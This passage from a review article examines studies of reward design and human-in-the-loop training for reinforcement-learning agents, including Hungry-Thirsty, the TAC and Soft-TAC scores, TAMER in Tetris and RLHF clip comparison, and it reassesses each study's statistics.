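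The thread is good evidence that some users want better debugging displays, but the people who replied are not a representative sample, and several asked for faster simulation instead. Software could meet the request about rewards only in part, by flagging a reward term that never changes or is much larger than the others. It would probably miss a miscalculated reward like the one in the block game.

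Some users struggled with the explanations as much as with the displays. One, who had done AI research at college, asked for a glossary, the reasons behind the settings in Unity's examples, and instructions for diagnosing problems from the graphs. Designers judge agents in different terms, and the studio designer whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed considered "Is it fun?" the most important test. The 15-second limit in Microsoft's example expresses a training setting in terms a designer already understands. Others have tried to teach designers about the technology, for example with QUBE, which is discussed later.

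### Where designers and engineers differ

Designers and engineers can want different behaviour from the same agent. One designer in Partlan and colleagues' study said that enemies in a stealth game need flaws players can exploit, because players feel clever when they outwit the enemy. Training for the highest return would tend to remove such flaws. The studio designer in the interviews wanted designers to do their own playtesting, because quality testers might report unusual but intended behaviour as a bug.

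Engineers also had to work within hardware limits. One had three milliseconds to choose actions for 24 opponents on seven-year-old hardware. The reinforcement-learning engineers also struggled with unstable game builds and training software, which understanding the policy better would not fix. The reinforcement-learning designer wanted to explore possible behaviours early in a project, but training required a specific task from the start.

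Even "no code" means different things to the two groups. The studio designer wanted to change a character without waiting for an engineer. One Unity user was happy to program in C#, the usual language for Unity, but wanted to avoid installing and learning Python.

Both groups found numerical settings hard to tune, including those in hand-coded agents. One engineer warned that changing one value without adjusting related ones could quickly and accidentally produce dangerous behaviour. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from having many interacting settings, whether or not the agent learns.

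The requirements that recur across these sources are:

| Requirement | Who raised it | What might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback | Reinforcement-learning engineers and a designer; the Electronic Arts team | A new agent overnight and small corrections within hours |
| Control over style | Seven interviewees; two designers in group sessions | Choosing between clips, or adjusting style weights after training |
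| Familiar vocabulary | A Unity user | Limits in seconds or wins, and a glossary |
| No unfamiliar code | A studio designer; Unity users | Forms and sliders for designers, C# for Unity programmers |
| Reasons for failure | 16 surveyed designers (6.50 out of 7); Unity users | Live monitoring, and replays linked to rewards |
| Return to a past moment | One designer in the group sessions | Rewinding and sharing a saved game state |

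### A workshop with novices

*MyoInteract*, the slider-based tool described earlier, combines several of these features. With its default configuration, it trains a simulated arm in about 36 minutes on a task that took an earlier system 6.9 hours on the same hardware. Its workshop had 12 participants, all researchers and practitioners in human-computer interaction. Eight were novices in reinforcement learning, three had intermediate experience and one was an expert.

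After a 20-minute tutorial, each participant had 15 minutes to set up a task. They could start from a ready-made configuration as long as they changed at least two settings. Training took 20 to 60 minutes, and participants then spent about five minutes judging the trained policy from videos and plots. In a questionnaire, they rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement that the task was easy to set up averaged 3.58, compared with 3.75 for judging the policy's quality and 3.42 for monitoring training. The averages combine novices and experienced users, and no comparison group used another tool.

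The comments help explain the ratings. Participants found videos an intuitive way to judge the arm's movement, and many also used success rates and reward curves. One participant wanted far fewer measures and a clearer explanation of each, and another wanted the measures linked to the behaviour they described.

All 12 participants completed a training run, which is stronger evidence that beginners can get through the process in one session than the ratings are. Eight said they were satisfied with their policies, but they were judging their own work, and the researchers report no independent test of those policies. The researchers did test policies they had trained themselves, which succeeded at least 95% of the time on a standard pointing task and moved in ways consistent with known patterns of human reaching.

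Several participants suggested improvements, such as changing the reward weights to make the arm less jittery. Each participant had time for only one training run in the session, so nobody found out whether those changes would have worked.

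## Experiments on designing reward functions

Experiments on reward design suggest that the untried changes from the MyoInteract workshop could easily have made the agent worse, because even people trained in reinforcement learning often write rewards that teach the wrong behaviour.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. In this process, they write a formula, train an agent, look at the result and edit the formula. The researchers also watched 30 people go through this process to see what it produces.

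### Trial and error in a small world

The task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. Its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

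The reward function consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The simplest choice, [0, 0, 1, 1], copies the score by giving 1 point for every step without hunger. Every learning algorithm available to the participants could learn from it.

The participants were 17 doctoral students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. In one hour, each chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and hyperparameters, trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 97% added some form of shaping.

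Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward function that did not encode the task, meaning that an agent could earn the most reward by doing something other than avoiding hunger. Many of these faults appeared only in some layouts. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions were correct, but when they were as far apart as possible, only 14 were. A developer who watched replays of only the first layout would have missed the faults specific to the second.

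The main cause was that people judged each situation on its own. In their comments, 83% of participants ranked the four situations from worst to best and assigned numbers to match, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward function was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

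With those numbers, the agent learns to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible on its own. At the water, it is hungry but not thirsty on most steps, and it earns 0.3 on each of them. Even if it is thirsty on one step in ten, it averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be nine steps away. On a round trip, the agent earns about 2.7 on the way there and 10 during the ten or so steps of eating before thirst returns, then loses 9 on the way back. That is 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and the true figure is lower because the agent will often become thirsty before it reaches the food.

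Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, where a reward function works well with one algorithm or group of settings and badly with others. In simulations, they trained agents with 5,196 reward functions, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and each time ranked the functions by the agents' scores on the task. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the two rankings. When they instead changed the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05, it was 0.11. A developer who settles on a good reward function and then adjusts the discount factor may therefore have to redesign the reward function.

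To test the participants for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward function each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried one that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. In one case, agents had about 28 steps without hunger per run when trained on the rejected function and 0.2 when trained on the submitted one.

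The 68% figure depends on a generous definition. A "clear" win meant 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs, an average of only four steps per 200-step run. Losing with any one of three algorithms was enough, even if the participant had chosen a different one, and people who tried more functions had more chances to be counted. The high rate of shaping is also less surprising given that shaping can speed up learning and a $10 bonus went to the ten participants whose agents scored highest over all of training. The 53% figure is firmer because the researchers calculated the best policy for each reward function directly, so it doesn't depend on how well a particular agent learned.

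### A score for reward functions

A developer could catch some of these mistakes by checking how a reward function adds up over whole trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, reduced this check to one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person first ranks some recorded trajectories. A program then calculates each trajectory's return under the proposed reward function and goes through the pairs, checking whether the trajectory that the person preferred also has the higher return:

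TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, so it gives 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

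Muslimani and colleagues illustrate TAC with a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. The fourth option, risky driving, ends in a safe trip 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks risky driving above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The reward function agrees with people's preferences on five of the six pairs of options and disagrees on one, with no ties, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

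The developer can now try a larger crash penalty. At 90 points, risky driving averages 0 and ties with staying parked, which raises TAC to 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. At 100 points, risky driving averages −1 and TAC reaches 1. The developer can test these penalties without training an agent, which avoids the wait of days or weeks that the interviewed game developers described. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number changes RLInspect's confidence score but not TAC. The safe form of reward shaping also leaves TAC unchanged, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions.

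TAC covers only the trajectories that the person ranked. If none of them shows an agent drinking forever, a reward function that encourages this behaviour could still score well. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting varied behaviour, for example from partly trained agents with different reward functions. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories had a correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. A game with more varied situations might need many more trajectories.

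### Choosing between two reward functions

To test whether TAC helps people, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 self-identified reinforcement-learning practitioners, all of whom had done research in the field. They chose one reward function from each of several pairs for Hungry-Thirsty, aiming to match a domain expert's preferences. They could always see the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and watch clips of them.

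Each person worked under three conditions. In one, they saw only the two reward functions, and in another they also saw each function's TAC. The third condition added a parallel-coordinates plot, which lists the trajectories on two vertical axes, one in the expert's order and the other in the reward function's. A line joins each trajectory's two positions, and lines cross where the orders disagree. A choice counted as correct if agents trained with the chosen reward function did better at the task.

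| What participants saw | Share of correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| TAC added | 0.93 | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| TAC and plot added | 0.95 | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

Compared with the reward functions alone, both TAC conditions led to significantly more correct choices and a lower workload. The time savings were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they exclude the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Participants also varied widely. With only the reward functions, six of the 11 did no better than guessing, while three made every choice correctly.

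The plot made almost no measurable difference. Eleven people made four choices each per condition, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.95 is about one choice out of 44. Even so, 73% of participants liked the condition with the plot best, and one valued seeing "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". The later evidence on over-trust shows that such a preference is a poor guide to a display's value. But the study was a weak test of the plot, because 93% of choices were already correct, which left little room for improvement, and no condition showed the plot without TAC. The plot might have been more useful on a harder task or without the TAC score. The results also don't show that video clips are useless, because everyone could watch them.

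The study also gave TAC unusually favourable conditions. The "domain expert" was a formula that ranked trajectories by their score on the task, and the same measure decided which choices were correct. A real expert would be less consistent. The two reward functions in each pair also tended to produce very different results. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with one function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger by the end of training, while agents trained with the other averaged about 30 or more. When a reliable score is on the screen, the best strategy is to pick the higher number, which a program could do alone. The experiment is good evidence that people will use such a score to make better decisions, but choosing between two finished reward functions is a small part of tuning.

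### Setting eight weights by hand

The follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), came closer to real tuning. Participants set all eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The weights covered changes in distance to the landing pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, as well as use of the side and main engines, crashing and landing safely.

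This time the expert was one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of those pairs. They set some weights, looked at the results and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. The researchers then trained agents with each person's final reward function and tested them in 125 landings, so the study measured a tuning outcome as well as a decision.

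Eleven self-identified practitioners took part, five in the control group and six in the TAC group. Both groups saw the return of every clip under their current weights, so control participants could find each disagreement with the expert by going through the pairs. Only the TAC group saw the overall score, so the comparison isolates the effect of that single number.

| Group | TAC of final reward function | Landings on the pad | Adjustments made |
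|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Control | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Control | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Control | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| TAC | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| TAC | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| TAC | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
| TAC | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| TAC | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| TAC | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |

The average success rate was 0.20 in the control group and 0.63 in the TAC group. The control group's 0.20 comes from one person whose agents almost always landed on the pad and four whose agents never did.

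Muslimani and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.042). Recalculating the p-value from the individual results shows that it comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which can also detect whether TAC made people worse, gives about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result is promising, but one or two different participants could have changed it.

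Workload averaged 2.81 out of 7 with TAC and 4.07 without it. The reported p-value of 0.018 is also one-sided, but it stays below 0.05 when doubled. So the evidence that the score made tuning feel easier is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it led to better agents. The TAC group also rated its experience in reward design slightly higher, at 5.8 out of 7 compared with 5.0. That difference was not significant, but with groups this small it could have contributed to the results.

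The individual results also show that TAC is only loosely related to the trained agent's performance. Agents trained with the reward function that scored 0.68 never landed on the pad, while those trained with the one that scored 0.62 always did. The two participants had chosen similar weights, though the first penalised tilting and engine use more heavily. Another participant set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. This reward function ranked the clips well (0.73), but the agents landed on the pad only 17% of the time, because an agent gets no useful signal from such a reward until it happens to land safely. A reward function can therefore rank trajectories correctly, which is what TAC measures, and still be hard for an agent to learn from.

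A low TAC score can indicate that a reward function is wrong without showing where the mistake is. Two people gave distance the wrong sign, which rewarded the lander for flying away from the pad. Their TAC scores were 0.41 and 0.42, and their agents never landed on the pad. One of them was in the TAC group and submitted the reward function after 16 adjustments despite the low score. A chart that split the reward into its components, like Vizarel's, might have exposed the mistake.

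The score didn't save much work either. The TAC group adjusted its weights 44 times on average, compared with 49.6 times for the control group. Both TAC studies also recruited people who already knew reinforcement learning. A game designer could probably rank landing clips as well as these participants, but knowing which of eight weights to change when the score stays at 0.6 is a different skill, and neither study tested whether novices have it.

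### Learning the weights from preferences

If a program can calculate TAC, it can also search for weights that raise it. The difficulty is that TAC changes only when a pair of trajectories swaps order or becomes tied. A tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on the score, so the program can't tell which direction is better. Muslimani and colleagues solved this with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

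Soft-TAC = average over all pairs of y × tanh(α × ΔG)

Here ΔG is the first trajectory's return minus the second's, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and α controls how sharply. With α at 1, a pair contributes 0.96 if the preferred trajectory's return is higher by 2, 0.10 if it is higher by 0.1, and −0.96 if it is lower by 2. Small changes in the weights now produce small changes in the score, which the program can use to increase the score step by step.

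The usual method for learning rewards from preferences minimises cross-entropy loss, which keeps strongly adjusting the weights for any pair they currently get badly wrong. If the person mislabelled that pair, the adjustment is in the wrong direction. Soft-TAC is almost flat at its extremes, so such a pair has little influence. The researchers demonstrated this with five comparisons, one deliberately mislabelled. The learned weight climbed to about 2.3 with Soft-TAC but rose only slightly with cross-entropy. However, the flatness also means that a correct label has little influence if the starting weights get that pair badly wrong.

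In Lunar Lander, the researchers learned the eight weights from all 148 preferences. The resulting agents landed on the pad 72% of the time with Soft-TAC and 60% with cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.63). People tuning with TAC achieved 63%, slightly below Soft-TAC, but they had seen only 15 of the pairs. The simulation's standard reward function, with weights already set, achieved 100%, so good weights existed that neither method found reliably.

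The researchers also used Soft-TAC in *Gran Turismo 7*, the racing game in which Capobianco and colleagues let users adjust an agent's style after training. To get fast driving, they automatically labelled 1,429 pairs of recorded runs by lap time and learned a single reward weight, for progress along the track. The learned weight was about 7 with Soft-TAC and about 0.5 with cross-entropy, compared with the default of 1. Lap times averaged 270 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277 with cross-entropy and 276 with the default.

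For driving style, experts watched races and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid, without seeing any statistics. Training on these preferences with Soft-TAC produced "aggressive" agents that collided and left the track more often than the other methods' agents, and "timid" ones that did both less often. Each method had only three training runs, so the researchers did no significance tests. They also didn't compare these rewards with hand-tuned ones, though a developer could have tried raising one progress weight.

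This approach is attractive for non-experts because their work consists of comparing clips, as in Microsoft Research's prototype. Someone still has to define the reward terms, and in the racing experiments the researchers also chose which weights to learn. The preferences here came from recordings made in advance. Giving feedback while an agent trains raises different problems, which the next section covers.

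### Rewards from language models and guided questions

A developer who can describe a task but can't write a formula could ask a language model to write the reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) cites one project of this kind, a manuscript by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, under review in 2026, that explores interactive reward design with a language model and a person who supplies preferences.

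Neither TAC study included rewards written by a language model, so they cannot show whether tuning by hand with a TAC score works better than asking a model for a draft. A draft could easily repeat the mistake from Hungry-Thirsty, with reward values that each look reasonable but together produce the wrong behaviour. TAC works the same way whoever wrote the reward function, so a developer could rank a dozen varied clips and reject any draft that ranked them differently, though an agent might still fail to learn from a draft that passed.

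Shi and Knox's own framework replaces the blank formula with a series of questions and is meant to let non-experts design rewards. The developer first lists the goals of a task and asks why each one matters. Someone designing a route planner might list avoiding traffic and avoiding construction, then realise that both are ways to save time. The developer then finds a measure for each basic goal, such as the trip time in seconds.

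The second step removes redundant measurements. The developer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set that accounts for all of them. For example, if only a trip's length determined its fuel cost, one term could cover both.

In the third step, the person answers "would you rather" questions about invented trajectories, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose the reward depends only on time and money. A person who would pay $4 to save ten minutes values a minute at more than 40 cents. If they would not pay $8, they value a minute at less than 80 cents, and the next question can test 60 cents. With more reward terms, the program chooses each question to cut the remaining range of weights roughly in half. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, so the process stays manageable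 for small reward functions.

This would address the habit of scoring situations one at a time, because people compare the results of whole trajectories. But it is demanding for a non-expert, who must know which measurements cause which others. The questioning also relies on every answer being right. Someone who mistakenly says they would not pay $4 permanently rules out the correct weights, and all their later answers will still look consistent. Shi and Knox present the mathematics without an experiment or a user test, and describe the framework as a possible step towards an interactive system for people without reinforcement-learning training.

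## Experiments on training and steering agents by hand

Someone who can't write a reward function can still watch an agent practise and judge what it does. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of help a person can give during training: a judgement of the agent's behaviour, advice on its next action, a choice between alternatives, and a demonstration. None of these requires a formula, but what the agent learns then depends on how long the trainer keeps going and what the trainer pays attention to. A chart on the trainer's screen may affect both.

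### Rewarding one action at a time

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is one of the simplest methods. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of an action (+1) or another to disapprove (−1), pressing repeatedly for a stronger judgement. The program learns a formula Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the trainer would judge action a in situation s. The agent has no reward function and takes the action with the highest prediction. After each judgement r, the program adjusts the formula to narrow the gap between r and Ĥ(s, a).

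In the Tetris version, the agent chooses where each falling piece lands, and the formula uses 46 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. Suppose the formula had only one feature, so that its prediction was a weight w multiplied by the number of new holes, and w started at 0. The agent drops a piece that leaves two holes, and the trainer presses the disapproval key once, giving a judgement of −1. The prediction was 0, so the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the standard correction changes w by 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The formula now predicts −0.2 for any placement that adds one hole and 0.2 for any that removes one, so a single key press affects many later choices.

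The agent chooses its next action using only the trainer's predicted judgement of that action, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This works because the trainer already considers later consequences, for example by disapproving of a hole because it will block rows later. Value therefore doesn't have to spread back slowly from a distant goal, as it did in the soccer example. However, the agent learns to earn approval without using the game's score, so nothing corrects a careless trainer's mistakes.

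### More feedback, but not a better agent

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) reported an early controlled test of whether charts help people train an agent. Seventy people aged 19 to 63 signed up online to train a Tetris agent as often as they liked over seven days. Some had a background in AI, and at least eight could not program. Nineteen never started or used the wrong ID when they returned, leaving 51 people in three randomly assigned groups. One group saw only the game. Another also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, and the third saw a similar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each placement.

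Uncertainty here meant how far the current board was from boards on which the trainer had already given feedback:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

The three distances d are those to the nearest, second-nearest and third-nearest such boards. If they are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. Once the trainer gives feedback on the current board, that board becomes the nearest, at distance 0, and the uncertainty drops to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. The drop is the same whether the trainer approves or disapproves, and whether or not the judgement is sensible. Li and colleagues chose this simple measure because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible.

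| Chart | Trainers | Feedback, compared with no chart | Final lines cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645.1 |
| Performance | 16 | 165% more | 1,241.8 |

The group with the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback, but its agents had the lowest average score. Neither chart group's score differed significantly from that of the group with no chart (p = 0.24 for uncertainty and 0.27 for performance). Those p-values are one-sided, and two-sided tests would give about 0.5 for both. There is stronger evidence that the charts increased feedback, with two-sided p-values of 0.03 for the uncertainty chart and 0.07 for the performance chart.

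In the abstract, Li and colleagues write that the agent's performance "increases only in response to the addition of performance-oriented information", without mentioning significance. In the text, they acknowledge that the differences are not significant and suggest that the sample may have been too small. They also point out that the uncertainty group scored worst throughout training. But the scores at each stage come from the same agents, and once a trainer stopped, the agent's final score was used for all later stages. A few weak agents could therefore keep the group's score low throughout.

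The two charts also seem to have changed how often people gave feedback. Trainers with the performance chart trained for 565% more placements than the group with no chart but gave only 165% more feedback, so they gave feedback about 40% as often per placement. Trainers with the uncertainty chart gave feedback about 30% more often per placement than the group with no chart. These rates come from dividing group averages, so a few very persistent people could have skewed them.

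### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues explain the results with a maxim from management research, "you get what you measure", meaning that people who see a number try to improve it and pay less attention to everything else. On this account, the performance chart kept trainers focused on clearing lines, while the uncertainty chart gave them a bar they could shrink by pressing either key.

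To look for signs of this, the researchers mapped every board with principal component analysis, which RLInspect also uses for its state maps. One direction on the map ran from stacks that were high in the middle to stacks that were high at the sides. Trainers with the uncertainty chart gave feedback on a wider range of these shapes, including many stacks that were high in the middle, where Li and colleagues thought feedback would help little. Within this group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better agents. These results fit the explanation, but that direction accounted for only 9.5% of the variation between boards.

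Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, further analysed data from the same 51 people. They took the feedback from the group with no chart and simulated distracted trainers by adding random approval or disapproval to some of the placements that had received none. When they did this 25% of the time, the retrained agents had about the same score and average uncertainty as the real uncertainty group's agents.

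The simulation shows that a moderate amount of random feedback can produce a drop of this size, but not that the trainers gave random feedback. The researchers tried several percentages and picked the one that matched best, and even then the simulation overestimated the agents' uncertainty after the first 400 placements. They infer that trainers became more distracted once the agent had stopped improving.

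The article also reports that, among trainers who had the uncertainty chart, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire had worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). This was one of 24 correlations in the analysis, and at least one would probably have looked significant by chance. If the correlation is real, a plausible explanation is that people who sympathised with an uncertain agent tried harder to reassure it.

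The maxim is plausible, and the formula for uncertainty shows how a trainer could make the chart look better without helping the agent. The evidence that this made the agents worse is much weaker. Displays that draw attention to the wrong measure are discussed later, with over-trust and other forms of misuse. A developer who tunes only to raise a TAC score also risks pursuing the wrong measure, but the risk is milder because TAC depends on what a person prefers.

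Later studies were larger but had a different focus. In *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback*, Li, Hung and colleagues studied 85 people who received feedback designed to make trainers compete. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson studied TAMER with 561 people at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. Li, Dibeklioglu and colleagues, also working with 561 people, summarise the earlier research as showing that trainers give plenty of feedback at first and very little later, and that telling them how their agent compares with other people's can greatly affect both their engagement and the agent's learning. This work builds on the idea of showing performance, but doesn't settle whether showing uncertainty does harm.

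### Choosing between clips

Many people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each action. Microsoft Research's prototype relied on such choices between clips, and the general method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The network that learns from the choices, known as the reward model, gives each clip a predicted return R. The usual formula turns two predictions into a probability:

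P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the reward model predicts a return of 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, it gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses B, training moves the two predictions towards each other. The agent then learns from the reward model as it would from a hand-written reward function and, unlike TAMER, takes later rewards into account. It produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

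The clips come from an agent that is still training, so a person can compare only what the agent can do so far. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of teaching a simulated robot to walk. Most early clips show it falling over. If the person only ever chooses standing over lying down, the robot learns to stand still, because moving risks a fall. The person also needs to make less obvious choices, such as crawling forward over lying still.

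Teaching an agent by comparing clips is also slow. Kompatscher and colleagues cite earlier research in which teaching a robot to walk forward took more than 700 comparisons. The program normally chooses which clips to show, so a person who knows what the agent needs to learn next cannot look for relevant ones.

### A map of behaviour

Kompatscher and colleagues built a visual tool to deal with both problems. It measures how similar the clips are, using a method that can match movements performed at different speeds. It groups the most similar clips, merges those groups into larger ones, and draws them as concentric rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and segments further out are increasingly large groups. Clicking a segment plays its clips.

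The researchers tested this grouping against two kinds of scatter plot, including the principal component maps described earlier. In ten cases where they knew the true reward, the ring chart's groups contained clips with more similar rewards than clusters taken from either plot. Because the user judges whole groups, a group that mixes good and bad clips would produce wrong preferences.

The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong and chooses the better group. The program turns this choice into several preferences between individual clips. Groups of eight and five clips could make 40 pairs, but the program samples only eight, enough to use every clip at least once. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all the pairs, training often got stuck on a mediocre policy.

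Coloured lines across the middle of the chart show past choices, and grey lines suggest new ones. To find suggestions, the program trains three reward models from different random starting points and looks for clips on which they disagree. It scores each pair of groups as follows:

score = disagreement between the groups / (size ratio × disagreement within the groups)

Two groups of equal size score 6 if the disagreement is 0.6 between them and 0.1 within them. The score drops to 3 if one group is twice as large as the other. The program therefore favours groups of similar size whose members the models already agree about.

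The grey lines show uncertainty, like the chart in the Tetris study, but they point to a particular comparison and don't give the user a bar to shrink. The tool also hides the reward models' predictions to avoid influencing the user's choices.

The researchers used the tool themselves to teach simulated robots movements that had no ready-made reward function. One robot learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences given in 34 minutes, and another learned to do the splits from 616 preferences given in 40 minutes. These examples show that the method can work for people who know it well.

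### Simulated raters and real ones

The paper's headline result is a 69.34% increase in the return of the trained agents. Both the robots and the raters were simulated, though a reader could easily take the abstract's phrase "in six simulated robotics tasks" to mean that people trained simulated robots.

Kompatscher and colleagues wrote three programs to simulate human raters. All three judged clips by their true reward plus random noise, which imitated human error. The pairwise rater compared two clips at a time, and the groupwise rater compared groups of up to eight. Disagreement among the reward models determined which clips these two raters compared. The interactive rater represented a person exploring the ring chart. It chose its own groups, using their true average returns to spread its comparisons evenly from bad behaviour to good.

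That gives the interactive rater an advantage a person wouldn't have. A user sees a ring of unlabelled segments and has to play the clips to find out what they contain. Kompatscher and colleagues themselves call the display quite abstract until the user selects something. The simulation therefore shows how much the tool could help someone who always knows roughly how good each group is.

The researchers trained five agents per method on each task. On average, the interactive rater's agents beat the pairwise rater's in all six tasks, and the overall difference was significant (p = 0.009). The gain varied widely. The average return rose by 68% on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot (from 1,221 to 2,053), but by only about 1% on two of the simpler tasks. The 69.34% figure is an average of rescaled scores, so it doesn't mean that a typical agent's return was 69% higher.

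The interactive rater also gave more preferences, 690 on average compared with 400. When the researchers gave every method the same number of preferences, the interactive rater still did better than the pairwise one, but not significantly (p = 0.078). The groupwise rater did significantly worse than the pairwise one. Comparing groups therefore seems to help mainly by producing more preferences. Any further benefit came from choosing good comparisons, which relied on knowing the true returns.

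Kompatscher and colleagues then tested the tool on ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work and had 2.5 years of experience on average. After 30 minutes of practice, each person trained a Hopper agent once with ordinary pairwise comparison and once with the ring chart, in varied order. They gave feedback for 21 minutes in each session, and the program retrained the agent every three minutes. When using the ring chart, they were told to follow the tool's suggestions two-thirds of the time.

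| Result | Pairwise comparison | Ring chart |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences in 21 minutes | – | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of trained agents | 648 | 1,043 |

The 86.7% increase is in the number of preferences the program generated, not the number of decisions people made. One choice between two groups of eight counts as eight preferences. The extra preferences are useful for training, but they don't mean that people made judgements almost twice as fast. The ring chart also produced more errors in total, despite its lower error rate. In the time it took to produce 100 preferences by pairwise comparison, of which 12.8 were wrong, the ring chart produced about 187, of which about 20 were wrong.

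The average return was 60.9% higher with the ring chart, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance because the sample was small. Seven of the ten people got a better agent with the ring chart. If the two tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in three. The four best agents all came from sessions with the ring chart, and one scored more than 2,500, so a few very good sessions account for much of the difference.

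On Hopper, the proportional gain was similar for the experts and the simulated raters, which is mildly reassuring about the simulation. But with either tool, the experts' agents earned only about half as much as the simulated raters' agents. This may be because the program retrained the experts' agents for only about two minutes after each round. Even so, the simulated returns are a poor guide to what a developer would get in an afternoon.

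The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, where some of the work took place, published a summary for the public, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*. It reports that the simulated robots performed "up to 60% better when trained by users" with the visualiser. The summary correctly credits users, because the figure matches the experts' result rather than the simulated one, and it mentions the small number of participants. But 60% was the average gain, not the maximum, and the summary doesn't mention that the difference might be due to chance.

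Participants rated the ring chart as more efficient and more useful than pairwise comparison but harder to use. The person who trained the best agent in the study called pairwise comparison "less cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues conclude that users of the ring chart should be well trained and able to concentrate, and that the chart works best with fewer than 200 clips at a time. They present game designers and doctors as people who might benefit from more control over training. But everyone they tested already knew reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether a designer would find the chart worth the effort.

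### Steering an agent while it runs

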